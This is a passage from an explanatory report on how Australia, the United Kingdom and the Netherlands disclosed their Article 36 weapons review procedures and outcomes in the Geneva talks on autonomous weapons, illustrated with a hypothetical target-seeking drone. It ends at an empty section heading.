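# How Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands disclosed their weapons review practices at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

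## What is a weapons review, and must a state tell others about it?

A weapons review (also called a legal review or an Article 36 review) is a state's own examination of whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or way of fighting in some or all circumstances. The duty to carry one out comes from Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect victims of war. In most states that have a review procedure, the defence ministry runs it.

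Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands are among the states that used those meetings to describe how they review weapons or keep them under human control. International law did not require them to disclose most of what a review contains.

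### Who must review a weapon, and when

Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The Netherlands ratified it in 1987, Australia in 1991 and the United Kingdom in 1998, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

A state must review a weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. To apply this duty, lawyers use a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that advises governments on the law of war. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, advise a state that builds its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again during prototype testing, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state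 that buys a weapon should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review. A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state concerned, so an army that buys second-hand howitzers of a type it has never owned must review them too. A modification that changes what a weapon does requires a new review. The advice to start early is partly about money, since procurement can take years and a late review could find the weapon illegal after much of the money has been spent.

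Few states seem to conduct weapons reviews. Gilles Giacca, quoted on the ICRC's blog (ICRC 2016), put the number known to conduct their own at between 15 and 20, compared with 174 parties to the Protocol. His examples included the United States, which is not a party, so the share of parties known to conduct reviews is slightly lower than these figures suggest. *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Minor 2016), a briefing paper for the British campaign group Article 36, gave a looser figure of fewer than thirty states with a known review process. Both figures may miss states that review weapons without disclosing it.

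Some states outside the Protocol conduct reviews anyway. The United States set up a formal procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Lawand and colleagues argue that the duty arguably extends to every state, because international law already forbids all states to use illegal weapons, so a state acting in good faith has to check what it buys. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives two reasons to doubt that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. Many parties do not appear to comply with it, and the only two non-parties known to conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, do not call them a legal obligation. The United States treats its reviews as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law.

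Buchan finds a narrower duty to review weapons in the Geneva Conventions themselves, whose common first article obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. On his reading, a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but only against the law of war, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study stage, against every rule of international law that binds the state.

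### The legal tests

The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, and Article 36 does not require a state to foresee every possible misuse.

A reviewer first checks whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon. Treaties outlaw chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people permanently, and weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A 1997 convention also bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. Because states have joined different treaties, reviewers in different states can lawfully reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

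If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to general rules. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether to soldiers or anyone else. Since all weapons injure, the reviewer must weigh the expected wounds and deaths against the military purpose. States disagree about how to do this, and some also ask whether a less harmful alternative was available. Another rule forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The reviewer assesses this using technical evidence, such as accuracy, failure rates and the area a weapon covers. The Protocol also prohibits means of warfare expected to do "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, a high bar because the damage must be all three. Where no existing rule fits, Lawand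 and colleagues say the reviewer should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a fallback that lawyers call the Martens clause.

A weapon can pass review with conditions. Lawand and colleagues describe a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which an army would struggle to use lawfully against a few military targets in a crowded town. The reviewer can approve it and write limits into the rules of engagement, or ask for changes to the design. If the weapon fails outright, the state must stop developing or buying it.

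### When software chooses the target

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over twenty square kilometres of farmland, searches for armoured vehicles using software trained on thousands of images, then picks one and dives on it. A reviewer can measure how far an artillery shell tends to land from its aiming point. The drone's accuracy also depends on whether its software misidentifies a tractor as a troop carrier, and the error rate may change with mud, snow, low sun or a make of tractor missing from the training images. A good score on one test range is therefore weak evidence of how the drone will perform elsewhere.

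Another obstacle, according to Buchan, is that developers cannot always explain why systems built on neural networks act as they do, which is why people call them "black boxes". A lawyer can read the test report and still not know what the software has learned to look for. In Geneva in 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, raised the same problem with machine learning.

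The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a commander normally makes that judgement for each attack, in the field. The drone's operator does not know at launch which vehicle the software will pick or who will be standing beside it. Part of the judgement therefore has to be made in advance, by setting limits on area, flight time and type of target, and the reviewer must decide whether those limits are enough. As Minor observes, states have not agreed on how much human control the law requires, so reviewers have no common standard for that decision.

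### What the law requires states to disclose

Article 36 requires a party to determine whether a weapon is lawful, but it does not require the party to tell anyone the result, or even that it carried out a review. No international body checks compliance.

Article 84 is the closest thing to a disclosure rule. It requires parties to send one another their official translations of the Protocol and "the laws and regulations which they may adopt to ensure its application". They send these through the Swiss government, which keeps the treaty's records as its depositary. Lawand and colleagues conclude that a state must share its review procedures with the other parties but need not share the findings of a review.

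The treaty text only partly supports that reading. Article 84 does not mention weapons or procedures. Sweden created its review by government ordinance, which fits "laws and regulations", but the other five states whose procedures the ICRC had in 2006 used instructions, directives or orders from their defence ministries. A government could argue that an internal order to its own staff is neither a law nor a regulation. The ICRC's wording also varies. In one passage of its guide, it describes a duty to share. In another, which it later repeated on its blog, it writes that other parties "may ask to be informed", which sounds more like a duty to answer requests than to volunteer information. Practice fell short of both versions. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under ministry instructions, but did not make the instructions available. Whatever Article 84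 covers, it applies only between parties and gives the public no rights.

Outside the treaty, states were encouraged to share information about their weapons reviews even before the 2003 appeal that the ICRC usually cites. In 1999 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all the parties to the Geneva Conventions, encouraged states to exchange information on their review "mechanisms, procedures and evaluations". "Evaluations" arguably includes results. The 2003 conference asked for less, inviting states with review procedures to help the ICRC arrange a voluntary exchange of experience about them. Since then, the ICRC has maintained that states should share how they review weapons, and "not necessarily the outcomes".

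National law sometimes requires more disclosure. In at least four of the states that had made their procedures known by 2006, freedom-of-information laws covered the reviewers' decisions, with exemptions for national security. Lawand and colleagues report that most American review reports were unclassified and open to public request. The United States is not bound by Article 84, but a citizen had a better chance of reading one of its reviews than one from many states that are.

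### Five levels of disclosure

"Transparency about weapons reviews" can therefore mean several things. The scale below separates them, using the imaginary drone.

| Level | What the state tells others | In the case of the drone | Does the Protocol require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That it conducts reviews | "We review all new weapons" | Not expressly |
| 2. Procedure | Who reviews, at what stage, and whether the decision is binding | A legal office must approve the drone before the ministry signs a contract | On the ICRC's reading of Article 84, yes, to other parties |
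| 3. Criteria | Which rules the reviewers apply and what evidence they demand | Reviewers want test data on mistaken identification | Only so far as a law, regulation or shared procedure contains them |
| 4. Outcome | Whether a named weapon passed, failed or passed with conditions | The drone passed, for use away from towns only | No |
| 5. Reasoning | The full opinion, with its facts and legal argument | The error rates, and why the reviewers accepted them | No |

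Levels 2 and 3 cover disclosure of procedure, and levels 4 and 5 cover disclosure of outcome. A state does not have to follow the levels in order. For example, it could announce that a missile passed its review without explaining the test it had to meet.

The gap between levels 3 and 4 matters most to an outsider. Other governments can judge from a description of procedure and criteria whether a review system looks sound on paper, but they need to know its outcomes to tell whether it has ever stopped or changed a weapon. Minor wrote in 2016 that evidence of national reviews preventing the adoption of problematic weapons was lacking. While states keep outcomes secret, such evidence would be scarce even if reviewers rejected weapons every year, which weakens her criticism, but the secrecy also prevents governments from disproving it.

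### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its parties urged states to review new weapons as early as 2001. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussion since 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group is open to every CCW party, as well as observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. The GGE's original task was to explore and agree on possible recommendations.

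The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so a single determined delegation has considerable power over the wording. In 2019 the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone term from its final report because the United States insisted. The United States and Israel take part in the GGE but are not bound by the Protocol, so neither has any duty under Article 36 or Article 84.

States explain their policies to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) through statements and working papers. A working paper is a document that a state submits in its own name. The GGE considers it and lists it in an annex but does not adopt it, and the paper binds no one, including the state that wrote it. The GGE's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that delegations expressed appreciation for papers "presenting their national policies and positions". The submitting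 government decides what to include in its paper and how much to disclose.

The GGE has agreed a guiding principle on weapons reviews. It first appeared in 2018 as item (d) in a list of ten "possible" principles. In 2019 the GGE dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, which moved the one on reviews to (e). The CCW parties adopted the list that November. The principle repeats Article 36 almost word for word, requiring that when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "determination must be made" whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a government outside the Protocol can accept it without taking on new obligations.

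The principle does not mention telling others about reviews. The 2018 report mentions sharing information about them, but only among the options that delegations had proposed. In 2019 the European Union and the Netherlands argued for more transparency. Austria doubted that reviews would be enough, since each state conducts them at its own discretion and they do not produce international standards.

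Some states had disclosed their review practices before the GGE first met. Minor examined statements from the CCW's meetings of April and November 2015 and counted six states that had given a short outline of their review procedures: Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A short outline reaches level 2. She noted that calls for openness had so far focused on procedures and tended to leave out outcomes. The ICRC's 2006 guide had named a partly different group of six that handed over the documents behind their reviews: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The United Kingdom had withheld its instructions from the ICRC in 2006 but was outlining its procedure to the CCW by 2015.

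## What did Australia disclose about its reviews and its system of control?

Australia outlined its procedure to the CCW in 2015 and later submitted two working papers to the GGE. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, under the August 2018 session. The second, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, followed in March 2019. Reaching Critical Will's archive, *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, shows that Argentina submitted a questionnaire about states' review mechanisms to the same March session.

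Australia wanted to persuade other governments as well as inform them. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, quote an Australian Defence Force concept from 2020 that describes both papers as an attempt to demonstrate that existing humanitarian law can regulate current and envisaged weapons. Australia considered a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons premature, and saw no need for a specific ban "at this time" if states upheld the law they already had. A government that takes this position has to show that the law is being applied, and describing its reviews helps it do so. Australia's Geneva mission still strongly supported another year of talks in the GGE in November 2018 (*CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2018). An Australian Senate committee had gone further in 2015, writing that it was "not convinced" existing law and arms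 control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons, and urging the government to support international efforts to regulate them.

### The review procedure

The 2018 paper explained Australia's review process, according to the Defence Force concept. The internal rules for that process are in the Australian Department of Defence's *AG7* (2020), an instruction the department released under freedom-of-information law. AG7 came two years after the paper, so its details may differ from what Australia told the GGE.

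AG7 requires defence staff to involve Defence Legal, the department's legal office, whenever they study, develop, adopt or acquire a new or "materially modified" weapon. They must do so at every formal decision gate, where a project needs approval to continue. Contractors have the same duty if their contracts include it. Defence must complete the legal review before the weapon enters service. The ICRC advises states to finish earlier, before they sign a production or purchase contract. Under AG7, Australia could therefore pay for a weapon and then find it unlawful, although involving lawyers at every earlier gate should make this rare.

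The released documents also include legal criteria, which cover unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects and damage to the natural environment, and cite the Protocol's articles on disproportionate attacks and on choosing means that reduce harm to civilians. The treaty list that follows has eighteen entries, from an 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. It includes treaties on nuclear testing and outer space, which fall outside the law of war, and ends with a catch-all for any other international law that binds Australia.

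*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) is the clearest guide to the order of the questions in a review. Sanders and Copeland were legal officers in the Australian Army, writing in a personal capacity about the method that states generally follow. The reviewer first confirms that the object needs a review and identifies its expected use. The reviewer then applies the specific bans, the general rules, and finally the Martens clause and any relevant policy, before recommending that the weapon be found lawful, lawful with restrictions, or unlawful.

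Sanders and Copeland think this method is too narrow for autonomous weapons, and give the example of a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires it, the reviewer need not consider the rules on sparing an enemy who has surrendered or taking precautions before an attack, because the soldier must obey them and can be punished for breaking them. If the gun selects and fires at targets by itself, the reviewer must assess whether it can comply with each of those rules. The criteria released with AG7 already cite two rules of this kind, so Australian reviewers may consider more than the traditional method requires.

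As evidence, Sanders and Copeland want a table that pairs each legal rule with the conditions in which the weapon might operate, such as poor light, smoke, distance or a crowded street. Testers would first inspect the code, then run simulations and finally conduct physical trials. If the weapon fell short, engineers could improve it or the reviewer could restrict its task.

AG7 requires a new review when a modification is material. Material changes to a gun barrel or a warhead are usually easy to recognise. They are harder to recognise in software, which can change with every update, or without one if it continues to learn in use. Sanders and Copeland suggest that lawyers in the field could assess small operational changes, while larger ones, such as adding machine learning to a weapon that lacked it, might need analysis at the strategic level of government.

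### The nine stages

In the 2019 paper, Australia described everything that surrounds the review. It called this a system of control that "incrementally builds upon itself", as reported in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Devitt and Copeland list the system's nine stages, and Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, summarises their contents. The table combines the two accounts, but the boundaries between neighbouring rows are approximate because Devitt groups several stages together.

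| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Government direction, law, human rights and social values limit what anyone may develop |
| 2. Design and development | Designers settle the weapon's functions, where it should operate, its safeguards and how people will interact with it |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Engineers verify the software, measure reliability and identify limits; lawyers carry out the Article 36 review |
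| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The military accepts the weapon and trains people to use it lawfully |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners choose weapons for an operation, under guidance from the government and military leadership |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | They decide the limits within which the weapon will operate |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | The government approves the deployment, and the force plans its make-up, trains and certifies |
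| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations govern when troops may use the weapon |
| 9. After-action evaluation | The military examines how it used force, with an auditable trail of its decisions |

The legal review takes place in the third stage, though under AG7 lawyers should be involved earlier, during study and development. The later stages matter most when a weapon passes review with restrictions, because a reviewer can recommend that troops keep the weapon away from towns, but only training, settings and orders can put that recommendation into effect.

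### An illustration: from test result to rule of engagement

The example is again the imaginary drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles and dives on one. The figures below are invented, except for two distances from an example by Sanders and Copeland. Their drone can distinguish a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres when smoke or cloud obscures the objective.

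The government decides it needs a weapon against armoured columns and rules out any design that would attack people on foot (stage 1). Designers build in a recorder and let the operator set a search area and a time limit (stage 2). The department decides that the software may mistake no more than 5 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for armoured ones. At 300 metres, testers find 3 errors per 1,000 in clear air and 80 in smoke. At 30 metres in smoke, they find 4 (stage 3).

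In theory, the drone could therefore attack through smoke if it waited until it was 30 metres away. But it dives at 50 metres a second, so it would cover that distance in 0.6 seconds, which is too little time to turn away from a tractor. The reviewer recommends approving the drone but prohibiting attacks through smoke or cloud.

The army accepts the drone on that condition and teaches its operators why the condition exists (stage 4). Planners choose it for an operation in open country but not for one in a city (stage 5). Because smoke could drift in after launch, when the operator can no longer see the target area, the planners cut the flight time from forty minutes to ten and set the software to abandon an attack if the camera image becomes too hazy (stage 6). Before the unit leaves, technicians check that its drones run the software version the reviewers assessed (stage 7).

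The rule of engagement then prohibits launching if there is smoke or low cloud over the search area (stage 8), which the operator can check by looking at the sky or asking a forward observer. It does not mention error rates or distances, because the operator has no way of checking them.

A month later, recordings show that a drone dived on a combine harvester in a cloud of dust. Nobody had tested the drone in dust. The army adds dust to the rule the same day and sends the recordings back to the testers and Defence Legal, who decide whether the original approval is still valid (stage 9).

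### Control before the moment of attack

In the illustration, people chose the type of target, the area, the duration and the weather. The software did the rest, and no human approved the attack on a particular vehicle. The 2019 paper supports a legal claim that Lauren Sanders, by then at the University of Queensland, made explicit in April 2024 in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. She writes that with the right design and deployment controls, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

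She compares it to a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, the government has directed the military to acquire that rifle, testers have measured it, lawyers have checked it, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have given orders about when to shoot. The same approach can deal with judgements that a machine makes badly. For example, if the weapon cannot assess whether civilian harm would be excessive, its programmers or commanders can rule out strikes that require that judgement.

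Many European delegations took a different view in the March 2019 session. Digital Watch reports that they regarded meaningful human control as the only way to comply with humanitarian law. The term is disputed, but it refers to the degree of control that law or ethics requires. The two positions are compatible if control over area, time and target type counts as meaningful, but they conflict if a person has to judge each attack.

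The rifle comparison supports only part of Australia's case. It shows that control already extends over a weapon's whole life, but the soldier with the rifle also looks at the target before firing. No one makes that check with the drone, so the people working at the earlier stages have to anticipate whatever the soldier would have noticed. They can do this fairly well for a ship's defences against incoming missiles on an empty sea. They are much more likely to miss something on farmland at harvest time, where people come and go during a ten-minute flight.

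### Sanders's criticisms

Sanders supports the approach and calls it a "useful scaffold". Her first criticism is that it mostly renames how a modern military already buys and uses weapons. This makes it cheap and easy to follow, but also lets a military adopt the label without devoting any resources to the problems of autonomy. Australia's paper does give other governments the account of its practice that they wanted, but it is weaker as proof that existing controls are enough for autonomous weapons, because militaries developed those controls for weapons with human operators.

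A bigger gap is that, as Sanders notes, Australia has yet to specify the standards a machine must meet. In the illustration, the department allowed 5 errors per 1,000 vehicles, and she notes that real reviewers need a policy decision of this kind before they can say whether a machine's performance is lawful. Someone also has to decide which legal judgements depend so heavily on context that no software should make them. Sanders reports that people from the Australian government, universities and the defence industry made much the same point at a conference hosted by her university. She and Copeland had offered a starting point in 2020. In Galić, an international tribunal required a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and they suggested that a state might, as a matter of policy, demand more than that from a machine. The state would still have to make a political choice about what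 error rate counts as "reasonable".

Australia adopted a Defence AI Policy in March 2026. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the policy requires lawfulness (including under Article 36), adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026), an article in The Conversation, says the policy "reads more like a statement of intent". The Cove's essay describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and no articulated standard, written doctrine or explained procedure to follow. These accounts suggest that the policy left much of the gap in practical guidance unfilled.

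Sanders also warns that when responsibility is spread over many stages, everyone may assume that legal compliance is someone else's problem. After the attack on the harvester, the testers could say that nobody had asked for a dust trial, the reviewer could say that the test report did not mention dust, and the operator could say that the rules allowed the launch. Devitt and Copeland describe the opposite danger, in which the operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. Both could happen in the same case if investigators could not identify a responsible official and the public blamed the operator.

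The audit trail in Australia's system would help assign blame if it recorded who accepted each risk. Devitt proposes going further with an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care. Before a mission, a commander would sign a directive listing the authorised tasks and limits, and stating which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. This would make blame easier to assign, though a commander could still sign without understanding the software. Australia has not presented the directive as policy.

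### The expert meetings

Australia continued to disclose its practice at meetings of specialists. The Australian Defence Force's international law directorate convened one in Sydney in April 2024, following a first meeting there in March 2023. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Copeland, by then a colonel, chaired it. Government and outside experts came from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, but not from the Netherlands, Russia or China. Wolf and colleagues describe the group as a community of "like-minded States", so the governments most likely to distrust one another's weapons were not sharing information there.

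On the first day, government experts described how their countries review weapons, including autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Later discussions covered the role of industry, the security of autonomous weapons, shared definitions, and how transparent reviews should be. Participants also contributed to a separate set of "Elements of Good Practice". In August 2024 Australia submitted a working paper on the meetings to the GGE.

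The third meeting took place in March 2025 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to the UN timetable for the *Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Australia convened it with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the published report, says that governments again presented their national practices and that participants also considered work by the ICRC, campaign groups and academics to support reviews. The aim was the "voluntary sharing of national practices".

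Australia has therefore disclosed who reviews weapons, when they do it, and many of the rules they apply. This reaches level 2 on the scale of disclosure and much of level 3. It does not appear to have published the result of any named weapon's review, or how well its reviewers require autonomous systems to perform. There is a military reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew that the drone could not attack through smoke would light fires. That reason applies less to the fact that a weapon passed its review. In February 2021 Australia flew the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed military aircraft, on a pre-programmed route under remote supervision, and its air force announced an order for six. An outsider can work out from AG7 that Defence Legal would have to review any weapon fitted to such an aircraft before the weapon entered service, but not the result of any such review.

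## What did the United Kingdom and the Netherlands disclose?

At the August 2018 session where Australia explained its reviews, the United Kingdom submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*. Touchpoints are the moments when people interact with a weapon and can control what it does. The paper's subtitle, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, refers to "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". The British government was therefore looking for control both when engineers design and test a weapon and when commanders plan an attack. Seven months later, Australia presented its nine-stage system of control, which rests on the same idea.

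The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) had already used the word "touchpoints" in March 2018, when it asked governments to identify the touchpoints through which people could exercise the necessary control. It also wanted them to define autonomous weapons as systems without meaningful human control over identifying targets, selecting them and applying force. Under that definition, careful design and testing could not make up for a lack of control over the attack itself. A month before the August session, the campaign group Article 36 complained in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the Ministry of Defence had "until recently, offered little of substance" on such questions.

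The British government later submitted another paper on human control, with the caveat that it "should not be read as a formal representation of UK policy". Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* quotes that caveat but still calls the content useful. Because of the caveat, other governments cannot treat the paper as an account of what British forces do. The UK government was more direct at the GGE in 2023, where it described building accountability into the whole life of a weapon as "UK practice" and said that human responsibility requires a clear account of how people exercise control and where that control ends.

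### How British military lawyers review a weapon

The United Kingdom made its fullest disclosure outside the GGE. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is a short public account of the review procedure, written by the office that carried it out. Ten years earlier, the United Kingdom had not made its instructions available to the ICRC.

The reviewers were serving military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence think tank in Shrivenham. The centre sat outside all three services' chains of command, which gave the lawyers some distance from the people who wanted the weapon. They normally served three years in the post, but some weapons take much longer to develop, so the lawyer who first examined a weapon could easily leave before it was finished.

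A review takes place at three points:

- when the ministry decides to spend money on developing a capability ("Initial Gate")
- when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon ("Main Gate")
- when the finished weapon enters service.

All three points come under weapon development in the touchpoints paper. The review can still affect targeting, because the lawyers may record limits on how troops use the weapon. The second point is close to the ICRC's advice to finish a review before signing a contract, whereas Australia's internal rules require the review to be finished by the time the weapon enters service.

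One lawyer follows the project and drafts the advice. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer reviews and signs the advice. The lawyers ask for test results, including live firings and computer modelling, and list what they received in footnotes so that later readers can see the evidence for the conclusion. If troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up afterwards.

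The ministry requires legal reviews for a broad range of items, including gunsights, laser designators, data links and "software used for processing target data". Even a program that only suggests targets to an officer would therefore need a review. A new use for old equipment would also need one. When the lawyers decide that an item such as a radio needs no review, they record this in a document called a "non-review".

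The British account also calls for a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, whereas Australia's rule covers only "material" modifications. Taken literally, the British rule would send many software updates back to a legal branch with three lawyers, and the ministry does not explain how they would separate important updates from trivial ones. The British account mentions autonomous systems only as a subject that has attracted outside attention, and gives no test for them to pass.

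In autumn 2015, more than seven years before Australia's first expert meeting, the centre held what the ministry calls the first international forum on weapons reviews. The fourteen participating states discussed their procedures among themselves and in open sessions with selected academics, procurement staff and defence industry representatives.

The ministry writes that reviews can assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. It also warns that national security will always limit openness, because reviews deal with classified material about how weapons perform. In its account, the ministry names no weapon and reports no outcome, and it does not appear to have published a review result for any named weapon elsewhere. The public therefore has to rely on the description of the procedure for assurance. The ministry says that early legal advice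 could save it from wasting significant resources, but gives no example of a weapon that its lawyers stopped or changed.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its account of the procedure on 11 March 2016 and lists no update since. According to its government web page, *Defence Futures*, the centre became a new organisation in 2024, and a later reform turned that into Defence Futures and Force Design. The legal branch may have moved with it, but a reader of the 2016 account cannot tell who reviews British weapons today.

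### The Dutch commission

In the Netherlands, a commission of senior officials advises the defence minister, who decides whether the armed forces may use a weapon. The government set up the commission on 5 May 1978, nine years before ratifying the Protocol. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014), a ministerial decision, re-established it in its current form as the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. Its work covers only conventional weapons, which excludes nuclear weapons.

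The chief of defence chairs the Dutch commission, and the ministry's director of legal affairs is deputy chair. The other members are the heads of policy, procurement and military healthcare. Decisions must be unanimous, so the legal director can block an approval, but the chief of defence or the head of procurement can also block a finding that a weapon is unlawful. British reviewers worked outside the services' chains of command, whereas the Dutch ministry chose people with authority inside the organisation because they could make sure that staff followed the advice.

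A working group does the detailed examination. A legal official chairs it, and its members represent the army, navy, air force and military police as well as the planning, procurement and medical branches. Defence staff must consult the group twice, first when they define what they need and again when they choose a product. The second consultation must come before they ask manufacturers for quotations or make any other commitment. The ministry's reason was that cancelling a project late could expose it to claims for damages.

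The commission should in principle also examine every new tactic and doctrine, but the ministry acknowledged in the 2014 decision that this does not happen in practice. A separate council approves formal doctrine, and commanders' legal advisers assess the rest.

### What the Netherlands told the GGE

The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted *Weapons Review Mechanisms* (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.5) in November 2017. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it alongside a separate Dutch paper on autonomous weapons in general. The joint paper explained how national reviews work, described their benefits and difficulties, and encouraged states to share their experience with them. It concerned procedure, and the Dutch public could not read the commission's opinions at that time either.

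The Dutch delegation went further in 2019. The statement by the Netherlands (2019) is dated 26 April, but the correct date is probably 26 March. The GGE met in March, and a statement by the campaign group Article 36 (2019) on another part of the same agenda item is dated 26 March.

The diplomat Reint Vogelaar told the GGE that a Dutch review involves legal, operational, technical, medical and political specialists. Higher-level officials from several disciplines then examine the result, and the minister gives final approval. The law comes first, but the reviewers also consider politics, the environment and the likely effect on public opinion, so they can object to a weapon that is legal.

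Vogelaar praised Australia's 2018 paper as "very transparent" but called for more openness than it offered. The Netherlands wanted greater transparency about review outcomes and suggested that governments "might consider" releasing them where possible, either publicly or in confidence to other states.

He also said that when the defence ministry tells parliament it is buying a weapon with autonomous functions, it reports what the review found about meaningful human control. These letters to parliament are public. On the scale used earlier, this is disclosure of outcome, though on only one of the questions that a review covers.

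The value of that disclosure depends on what "meaningful human control" means. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers declined to adopt a specific definition. They accepted that the type of target, the length of use, the area and the surroundings all matter, and argued that the right degree of control depends on the situation, with less needed at sea than in a crowded town. That is reasonable, but a member of parliament who reads that a weapon allows meaningful human control also needs to know for what kind of operation and by what standard.

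### From "sensitive" to public

When Vogelaar called for openness, his ministry was still keeping the commission's opinions from the public. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the American military academy at West Point, published an account of the change by J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the ministry's head of international law, in its *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). He writes as an insider, since he is the commission's secretary and in that role also chairs the working group.

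He writes that until 2019 officials treated the opinions as "sensitive" because they contained operational and commercial information, although they were not formally confidential. The Netherlands was willing to discuss the commission's work with other governments. In 2019 the commission advised the minister to go through all its past opinions for possible publication. That exercise ended in 2020 with advice to release almost all of them, with deletions where necessary, and to publish new ones without waiting for a request. The opinions are now on the government's website, in Dutch.

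The Open Government Act, which took effect on 1 May 2022, treats government information as public unless an exception applies and requires agencies to publish as much as they can on their own initiative. The advice to publish came two years earlier, so the Act alone cannot explain the change. Boddens Hosang points to a wider effort at the ministry to strengthen accountability and public support, set out in a 2018 white paper and a 2020 strategy. The Act mainly made the change harder to reverse, because officials now need a legal ground for withholding an opinion.

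### What the ministry can still withhold

The first ground for withholding information is national security, but Boddens Hosang warns against treating everything about weapons as secret. Many weapons are visible once troops deploy them, and manufacturers advertise what their products do. Before withholding a fact, officials should check whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already released it. An army's ownership of a weapon is usually less sensitive than its plans for using it in a particular operation, and reviews deal only with the weapon.

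Foreign relations are another reason to withhold information. A supplier state may have provided information on condition that it stays classified, or export rules such as the American controls on arms may restrict its release. The Act also protects information that companies supply in confidence, and information whose release could damage their market position. In weapons reviews this mostly means ingredients and manufacturing methods. Opinions once contained more of this material because the reviewers also considered the health of Dutch personnel. A separate procedure now covers health, so recent opinions need fewer deletions.

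None of these grounds requires the ministry to withhold a whole opinion. Officials can delete a sentence or a paragraph, or write a public opinion with a classified annex. They can also let members of parliament read a document in confidence, but the members may not then refer to it in public debate.

A confidential annex would help with the imaginary drone that cannot attack safely through smoke. The reviewers could publish an opinion saying that they approved the drone with conditions and explaining which rules they applied, and keep the condition about smoke in the annex. Citizens would know that the reviewers had found a problem and restricted the weapon, but could not judge whether the restriction was strict enough.

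### Reading a published opinion

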